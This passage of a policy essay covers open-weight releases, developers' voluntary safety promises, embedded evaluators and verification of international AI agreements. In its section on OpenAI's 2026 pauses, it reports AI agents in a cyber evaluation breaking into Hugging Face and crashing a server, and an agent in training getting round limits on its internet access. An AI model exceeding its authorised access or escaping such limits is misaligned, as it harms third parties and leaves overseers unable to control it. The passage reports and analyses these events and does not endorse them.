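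But Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights soon afterwards. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same set of flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of a rival's open model. If the result is right, though, this particular ability went from a restricted model to one that anybody can download in less than five months. By then, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model.

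Restricting access to a model mostly delays the spread of its abilities. The delay can still permanently prevent some attacks, because a criminal who gets a capable model later can't exploit a flaw that everyone has already patched.

### What defenders can do in four to seven months

Suppose software companies get a powerful new closed model on 1 January, and an open model matches it between May and August. A browser maker could find hundreds of flaws in January and protect most users by the end of February. The maker of a hospital scanner might find a serious flaw just as quickly, but need until April to check that the repair doesn't affect patients. If the hospital can't take the scanner out of use until June, attackers could use an open model that arrives in May to exploit the flaw before it is repaired. A scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business might never be repaired.

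Defenders have much less time once a fix is public, because the fix shows attackers where to look. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits for 8 of them without help. Epoch AI later tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into attacks on six successive releases, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the victim's computer.

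Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. The six releases covered less than six weeks, so an attacker could often have finished before the next update arrived. A lead of several months over open models doesn't protect against this. Software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), but the changed code is still visible.

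The same experiment also had better news for defenders. Epoch's researchers spent around $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Anthropic's researchers got a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two publicly known Chrome flaws, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention, but they had told the model which flaws to use. The two results suggest that installing updates promptly makes people much safer. The Firefox attacks also relied on a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about until Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Independent researchers had made the browser safer with a model that anyone can download, as supporters of open weights predict.

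Open models usually catch up within four to seven months, which is too short to prepare almost any biological defence. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was the fastest vaccine development in history, and it still took longer than seven months. Sewage monitoring, stockpiles of masks and a screening law can each take years, so governments would have to start on them well before anyone builds a dangerous model.

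### Cheap attacks and permanent releases

Critics of the resilience approach reply that some attacks are cheaper than any defence. An attacker can spend $1,000 on an exploit, and the organisations it threatens may spend millions on repairs. This gap is less worrying than it sounds, because rich countries can outspend criminals many times over and one repair protects every user who installs it. Resilience depends on whether there is a defence that society can afford and put in place in time, and for most software there is.

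The critics have a much better case when the threat is an engineered pathogen. Human bodies can't be updated automatically like software, and one successful attack could kill a great many people before a vaccine was ready. But the same weights contain a model's abilities in both biology and hacking, so a developer who releases them to help software defenders also releases the biological abilities. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models in both fields. NIST, the American standards agency, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

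Developers could try to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge first. Narayanan and Kapoor count this among the nonproliferation measures they generally oppose, because defenders lose whatever the developer removes. That loss is serious in cybersecurity, where thousands of organisations need to test their own systems. It matters less for pathogens, because the few laboratories that need such help could get it through vetted accounts.

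Nobody can take back released weights. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to stay ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected, but open release is the one policy on their list that a government can't undo. Altman says OpenAI once worried about releasing GPT-2's weights, a worry he now considers misplaced. He is right about GPT-2, but it was far too weak to break into computer systems, so its release is little evidence about the risk of releasing a model that can.

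Withholding a model achieves little if a similar one is already available, but a developer whose model sets a new high for open weights can't use that excuse. Z.ai was in this position in August 2026, and it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Two weeks is long enough to warn the makers of a few important programs, but far too short for hospitals to install the makers' updates.

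### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers in Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. These discussions are evidence of interest in the model, but they don't establish that it has caused damage.

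A count of successful break-ins before and after each major open-weight release would be useful, especially if it recorded whether the victims had installed the available updates. If break-ins rose mainly among organisations that hadn't updated, the best response would be to pay for faster installation. If they also rose among organisations that had updated, defenders would be losing, and the case for holding back weights would be far stronger. Better detection could also raise the count, so investigators would need to use the same detection methods throughout.

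In biology, waiting for real attacks would be reckless. Researchers could instead use current open models, with safeguards removed, to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial in a secure laboratory with harmless organisms. Regulators could also place undercover test orders with DNA companies and record how many they fill. If the models gave novices substantial help and the companies filled many of the orders, developers should keep the weights of such models closed until screening improved. If the models still made no difference, or the companies caught nearly every order, restricting open models on biological grounds would be hard to justify.

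## Do developers' promises hold when they become costly?

Most of the restraint that developers have shown so far is voluntary. No law required Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, or Anthropic to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Developers give up little by holding back while they are ahead and their customers are happy, but they give up much more when they have promised to withhold a model and a rival releases a better one.

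Some people expect developers to keep their promises even when doing so goes against their interests. Banks and hospitals won't give their data to a company they distrust, and researchers who joined a developer to make AI safer can resign and explain why in public. Staff also have leverage. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated by threatening to leave, although they were opposing the board that was supposed to guard the mission. Executives may also be sincere. Altman told Fortune that a roughly 10 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*.

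Others think competition gradually weakens any promise that a developer can revise on its own. On this view, executives' sincerity hardly matters, because a sincere executive whose company falls behind has less and less influence over how anyone builds AI.

### Two developers in a race

A simple model illustrates the argument from competition. Suppose developers A and B have each promised to withhold any AI model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its safeguards work. The numbers below are illustrative and represent how well each company does overall, counting its revenue, its position in the race and its share of the damage from any misuse.

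| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A breaks its promise | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by breaking its promise, whether B keeps its own (4 instead of 3) or breaks it (2 instead of 0). B reasons in the same way, so both break their promises and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

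This result assumes that breaking a promise carries no penalty. Suppose angry customers, departing staff and lawsuits reduce a promise-breaker's payoff by 1.5. If B keeps its promise, A now prefers to keep its own, because breaking it would yield only 2.5. If B breaks its promise, A still prefers to break its own, because 0.5 is better than 0. Each developer therefore keeps its promise only if it expects the other to do the same. This resembles Altman and Brockman's complaint that OpenAI often doesn't know whether its competitors follow comparable standards. If the penalty were greater than 2, both developers would keep their promises whatever they expected of each other.

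The model also assumes that developers make this choice only once, but they face it again with every new AI model. Suppose that the original numbers apply in each round, that one breach destroys trust for good, and that q is the chance of another round. Keeping the promise earns 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − q) in total on average. Breaking it earns 4 now and 2 in each later round, or 4 + 2q/(1 − q). Keeping the promise is worth more when q is above one half. But a developer that expects its next AI model to settle the race has a q close to 0. Promises should therefore be weakest just before someone builds AGI, which is when OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing is supposed to apply. The threat of losing trust also deters B only if A can see the breach, and outsiders can't easily see that a company has loosened a filter.

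A developer that cares enough about misuse might prefer to keep its promise whatever its rival does, in which case it faces no dilemma. So the table shows only that competition could lead a developer to break a sincere promise. To find out whether it does, we have to look at what developers have done.

### What compliance scores measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined the promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then gave each company a point for every indicator that they found support for in its own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five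 months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the commitment that matters most for preventing theft. Companies averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a careful company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the 11 also do little model development. Although the study measures disclosure well, it is a poor measure of what companies did, and it can't show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done without the promise.

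The Seoul commitments of 2024 are a clearer test because they required companies to publish a safety framework, and a company that hasn't published one has clearly broken its promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty eventual signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in mid-2026. Writing a document is about the easiest thing the signatories promised to do, so this is a bad sign for the harder promises, such as not deploying a dangerous model. The pledge also predicts little about how a company will act, since Z.ai later delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights even though no framework required it to.

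The other twelve published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural for a young field. They were more worried that the commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

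For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had seven reviewers grade nine companies using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies did much better on sharing information (B− to B+) than on existential safety, where none got more than a D+. The grades are averages of personal opinions, the reviewers chose their own weights, and some reviewers are well-known critics of the industry. But they looked at changes in the companies' promises, which a count of published documents would miss.

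Better evidence would come from people who can compare a company's framework with what its staff did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argued for such outside reviews and noted that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described these checks as limited, partly because no standard audit existed. Until one exists, the public depends heavily on pages like Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, where a company lists its own evidence that it is keeping its promises.

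### Promises that Google and Anthropic withdrew

After thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google decided in June 2018 not to renew it. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles. In a blog post about the new principles, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

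Google's history supports both sides of the dispute. Staff forced a rich company to give up some military work and make a specific promise, which lasted almost seven years. But Google dropped the promise after military AI had become a large market. Using AI in a weapon isn't necessarily misuse, since a country may need the weapon to defend itself. The case is relevant because Google set a clear limit and later decided, on its own authority, that the limit was wrong. Future of Life Institute reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

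In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the table above, Anthropic first promised to keep its word whatever B did, then only if B's behaviour made the sacrifice acceptable.

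Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). On a more generous reading, a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, and a company that no longer intends to stop alone is more honest if it says so beforehand. That may be a good reason for the change, but the change is also what people who distrust such promises predicted.

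Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that they did so before governments had put anything durable in their place. As far as is publicly known, all four developers revised their pledges before one was about to stop a particular model, so nobody can accuse them of a breach. A count of broken promises therefore leaves out such revisions, which are the most common way promises fail.

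### Do legal penalties discourage promises?

Under California's SB 53, large developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer could respond by promising less. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the best available test of this, because the company now has two frameworks. In May it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law, and it left the older Preparedness Framework in force. The table relies mainly on a comparison of the two by Not For Private Gain, which calls the newer one "watered-down".

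| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Must OpenAI halt development of a Critical model? | Yes, until it has specified safeguards | No such commitment |
| Do outsiders test models and safeguards? | OpenAI commits to working with them | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Does the Safety Advisory Group judge thresholds and safeguards? | Yes | It has no assigned responsibility for this |
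| Does it cover models that only OpenAI's staff use? | Yes | Largely not |
| Does it cover harmful manipulation? | Not since 2025 | Yes |

Most of these differences fit the theory that OpenAI kept its more burdensome promises out of the document it can be fined for violating. The company had some reason for caution, since critics have claimed that its release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated California's AI safety laws. But a document written for regulators would naturally include little beyond what the law requires. Legal duties can also lead a company to add promises, since the new framework covers manipulation, as Europe's Code of Practice requires.

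It is also too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned anything, because the Preparedness Framework still applies. The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing it at least once a year, and by September 2026 the text was 17 months old and still didn't reflect the company's new structure. OpenAI may have reviewed it and left it unchanged. If the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August keeps the duty to halt development, it will be harder to argue that penalties drove the company to promise less.

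The law seems to have increased the number of frameworks across the industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. When developers promise too little, a legislature can write the most important commitments into the statute, such as a duty to have outsiders test a model before release, so that a developer gains nothing by leaving them out of its own document.

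### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, and each time it presumably lost money or time. The August pause looks most like a promise kept under pressure. OpenAI had promised in April 2025 to halt work on a Critical model, and when Astra approached that level in cybersecurity, it paused some training and testing. It then kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

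The pause is limited evidence that OpenAI will keep its promises. The company paused only part of the work, and it resumed before it had rewritten the framework. The pause also came a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful, so we cannot know whether it would have stopped for the sake of the framework alone.

OpenAI's actions before the break-in are more revealing. Not For Private Gain has compiled a timeline from the company's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. This was an accident and not misuse, but any safety team might have to choose, as OpenAI did, whether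 to delay its work because of an ambiguous warning that nobody outside knows about.

In September an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's account of a report by OpenAI. The company then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions were expensive and probably good, but they didn't clearly fulfil an earlier promise. They also served OpenAI's interests, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and several states were already demanding explanations. It is unclear how long the pause lasted. AISI published results for a newer model, GPT-6.2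 Astra, on 1 December, but OpenAI may have done much of that model's training before the pause.

OpenAI's board committee had also delayed two models before May 2026. These delays would be better evidence that the company shows restraint even without a scandal if the public knew the reasons.

While newspapers and attorneys general are watching after a misuse incident, a developer loses less by stopping and more by continuing, so its behaviour in those weeks is a poor guide to how it will act later. Waiting for an incident to prompt restraint may be tolerable with extortion, but an incident involving an engineered pathogen may itself be a catastrophe.

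### Are the promised evaluators in place?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He didn't promise that Anthropic would slow down on its own, but he committed it to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

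Outside evaluators had tended to test finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Evaluators inside companies could also weaken developers' reasons to race, because each developer would have some assurance about what the others were doing.

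Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October.

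A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the main team at Anthropic with the team at OpenAI whose terms are best known. It draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and press coverage of the Apollo pilot.

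| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What is off limits? | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
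| Can the company change the report? | It can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrow redactions | It can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the team disclose the limits on its work? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic had therefore largely kept its pledge within five weeks, at least for one evaluator. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays another evaluator, Accenture, and said that pooled or government funding would be better.

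OpenAI has evaluators in place too, but it is hard to call their access employee-like. In Apollo Research's pilot, OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

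Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

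The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between these in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He is glad that OpenAI chose credible people when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy, because under it a company needs only an outside check on its controls. If OpenAI drops Altman's pledge, it will probably do so by substituting an easier commitment in this way, without announcing it.

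Neither arrangement has done much about misuse so far. OpenAI's evaluators mostly study whether models work against their developer. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, which protects customers' privacy but hides the accounts where most misuse happens. An evaluator would need to see different records to find out whether managers had switched off a safeguard for an important client.

### What METR found at Anthropic

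METR's separate study of Anthropic, which was already under way, shows what better access can achieve. Over about eleven weeks, METR researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff to see how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

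Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes a confidential version as saying that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

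This is a fairly serious criticism, and Anthropic let METR publish it in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public. That counts in Anthropic's favour, although investors may have been pleased to read that its models were improving twice as fast. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others to speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

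Anthropic didn't break any promise by making progress while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, because he asked the whole industry to slow down together. Given the payoff table, one would expect this from a developer that wants restraint but doesn't trust its rivals to join in.

### A fair test of a promise

A convincing test would start with a precise promise, made before the developer knew what it would have to give up to keep it. The developer would then have to choose between the promise and something it badly wanted, with no recent scandal pushing it towards caution, and outsiders would need to see what it chose. In 2026, OpenAI's August pause came closest to meeting these conditions, but the Hugging Face break-in undermines it as evidence.

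Suppose a developer's own tests show that its next model has reached a published threshold in biology, a month after a rival released a similar model. Its framework requires it to hold the model back until its safeguards meet a stated standard. An embedded evaluator records the test result that day. If the developer holds the model back for months, loses customers and leaves the threshold unchanged, then reputation or conscience can withstand competition. If it rewrites the threshold within weeks, or interprets the standard generously, then they can't. One case wouldn't prove much, but evaluators at several companies could gradually build a dated record of test results and policy changes.

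Anthropic may soon provide an early example, though not one about misuse. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its safety policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic could accept that and do what its policy then requires, or it could clarify the definition, as it did in May with its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

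## Can an international agreement be verified and enforced?

METR could study Anthropic from the inside because Anthropic gave it access. A government that suspects a rival of breaking an agreement can't count on the same cooperation. It needs checks that still work when the other side is trying to deceive it, and a way to respond if it finds a breach.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Good information may be enough to achieve restraint if both governments most want everyone to stop. If each would rather cheat while the other complies, they also need penalties.

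What inspectors have to check depends on the rule. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a modest rule: each of the two countries would declare any training run above an agreed amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop building larger models, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. A ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need similar checks and give governments a stronger reason to evade them.

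### What inspectors could check

Chips are the natural place to start, because few companies make them and a frontier training run takes thousands. In Belfield's scheme, each advanced chip would have a unique number in a register, and auditors would visit a random sample of owners to check that the chips were at their registered locations. If 1 percent of a country's registered chips were missing, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the country had hidden only 1,000 of a million registered chips, the chance would fall to 26 percent. The audit would never find chips that a smuggler or a secret factory had kept off the register.

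Auditors could also check chips remotely. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a reply comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the chip's work.

Large data centres are easy to see from space because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and large grid connections. Their power use gives a rough idea of how much computing they are doing, but doesn't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

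Records of the training run can help inspectors verify compliance. Operators can log which chips they used and for how long, and developers can save copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of training to see whether it turns one saved copy into the next. Even 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would need a lot of computing power. Chips could eventually produce cryptographic proof of what they had done without revealing the details, but Daley calls it conjecture that such methods would hold up against a state.

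Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Inspectors could then count the chips, look for tampering and compare the machines with the records. They would also learn things they weren't looking for, such as which buildings are used for military work.

The last source of evidence is people, since a large secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. In 1989 a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a biological weapons programme far larger than Western governments had thought. Informers can reveal sites that satellites would miss, but governments can't count on one coming forward.

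| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location | Export licences and sales records exist, but no international register | Misses smuggled and secretly made chips |
| Power use and satellite images | Ready to use for large data centres | Can't tell training from other work, and misses small sites |
| Records of training runs | Developers keep them, but proving them to a rival government is still a research problem | The operator can leave some chips out |
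| On-site inspection | Routine for nuclear and chemical plants, untried between rival governments for AI | Exposes military and commercial secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Some legal protection, for example in California, but no international scheme | Somebody has to take a serious personal risk |

Some parts of verification and enforcement could improve soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks both parties in Congress would probably support stronger action against chip smuggling, and perhaps protection for AI whistleblowers. Stronger action against smuggling would be useful even without a treaty, because the United States would know more about where its chips had gone.

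### How long would a hidden training run take?

An Nvidia H100 chip delivers roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second in ordinary training. At that rate, a thousand chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The prices below are based on about $31,000 a chip, and the power figures on 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling.

| Hidden chips | Price | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
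|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

(Scher and colleagues get two years for 16 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP because they assume less precise but faster arithmetic.)

A cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes, so a government would struggle to hide it. A government could easily hide 16 chips, but they would be nearly useless for training. A cluster of 1,000 chips is the difficult case because it would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use about as much power as a hospital, yet could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The same cluster would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would have a much easier job if the agreement only had to catch training runs of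 that size.

A government could also spread 100,000 chips over 100 warehouses. The run would be slower because the sites would have to keep exchanging data. Each extra site would also increase the chance of getting caught. If inspectors had only a 3 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

These times get shorter as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a cheat with 1,000 chips could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in less than three years, instead of eight, by waiting two years before starting. Training would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which those chips could do in under 11 months.

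An agreement could limit what a model can do instead of setting a fixed limit on computation. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, as a common measure for industry-wide limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Such a limit would cover a capable model that took little computation to train. But inspectors can only test models they know about, and a developer could hand over a weaker version than the one it uses.

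### Why these checks would miss most misuse

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A model does roughly two operations per parameter in use to produce one word fragment. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a long hacking operation that produced 10 million fragments would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP), or one fifty-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

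Sixteen chips could do this in about five minutes at full training efficiency, or in under an hour at a tenth of that efficiency. They also have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. So the clusters that inspectors could safely ignore when looking for secret training are large enough for a criminal gang to use. In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries about a later stage, when very capable AI runs on consumer hardware.

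Stealing a model avoids checks on training. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, it has obtained frontier models without a training run that anyone could detect. Daley adds that letting a reasoning model compute for longer before it answers can give it new abilities with no further training. Even if every large training run were declared and monitored under an agreement, people could still misuse the resulting models.

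Most misuse happens during deployment, so to detect it, somebody has to look at how people use models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that both the development and the deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

Suppose a treaty barred developers from offering a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless its safeguards had passed an agreed test. Before release, an inspector would record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the tested model or its filters. The developer would then have a few days to report any later change and any serious abuse it found. Auditors would pick several weeks at random and compare those reports with the fingerprints and logs on the developer's servers. This could reveal that a manager had switched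 off the filters for one customer. These checks wouldn't work for an open-weight model, or for a government that ran its own copy on machines the auditors never saw.

The choice of auditor matters more in a treaty than in a domestic agreement. Under the White House Accord, American developers choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* considers this an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But Beijing is unlikely to trust an auditor that OpenAI chose and paid, and Washington would have the same doubt about one that Alibaba chose. Both governments would probably want some of their own people on the audit team.

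### What arms control has managed to detect

According to *IAEA Solution* (2022), many people once expected the number of nuclear-armed states to rise within a decade. It didn't, apparently in part because the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build weapons.

IAEA inspectors have still missed a great deal. Before 1991 they regularly visited declared facilities in Iraq while the government ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. They detected cheating in North Korea in 1992, when samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. But governments failed to stop North Korea, which refused further access, eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

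By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, about 72,000 tonnes. Members can demand an inspection at any site in another member country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, yet investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Inspectors are good at confirming that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared, but much less reliable at finding weapons it hid.

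The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley mentions disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and also a practical difficulty. Unlike a missile silo, a fermenter has innocent uses, since it can make beer and vaccines as well as weapons.

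AI resembles both cases. A large training run is a bit like a missile silo, because it needs a big, expensive installation that others can find. Using a finished model is more like biology, where the same equipment does harmless and harmful work and outsiders have trouble telling which.

### Which nuclear lessons carry over?

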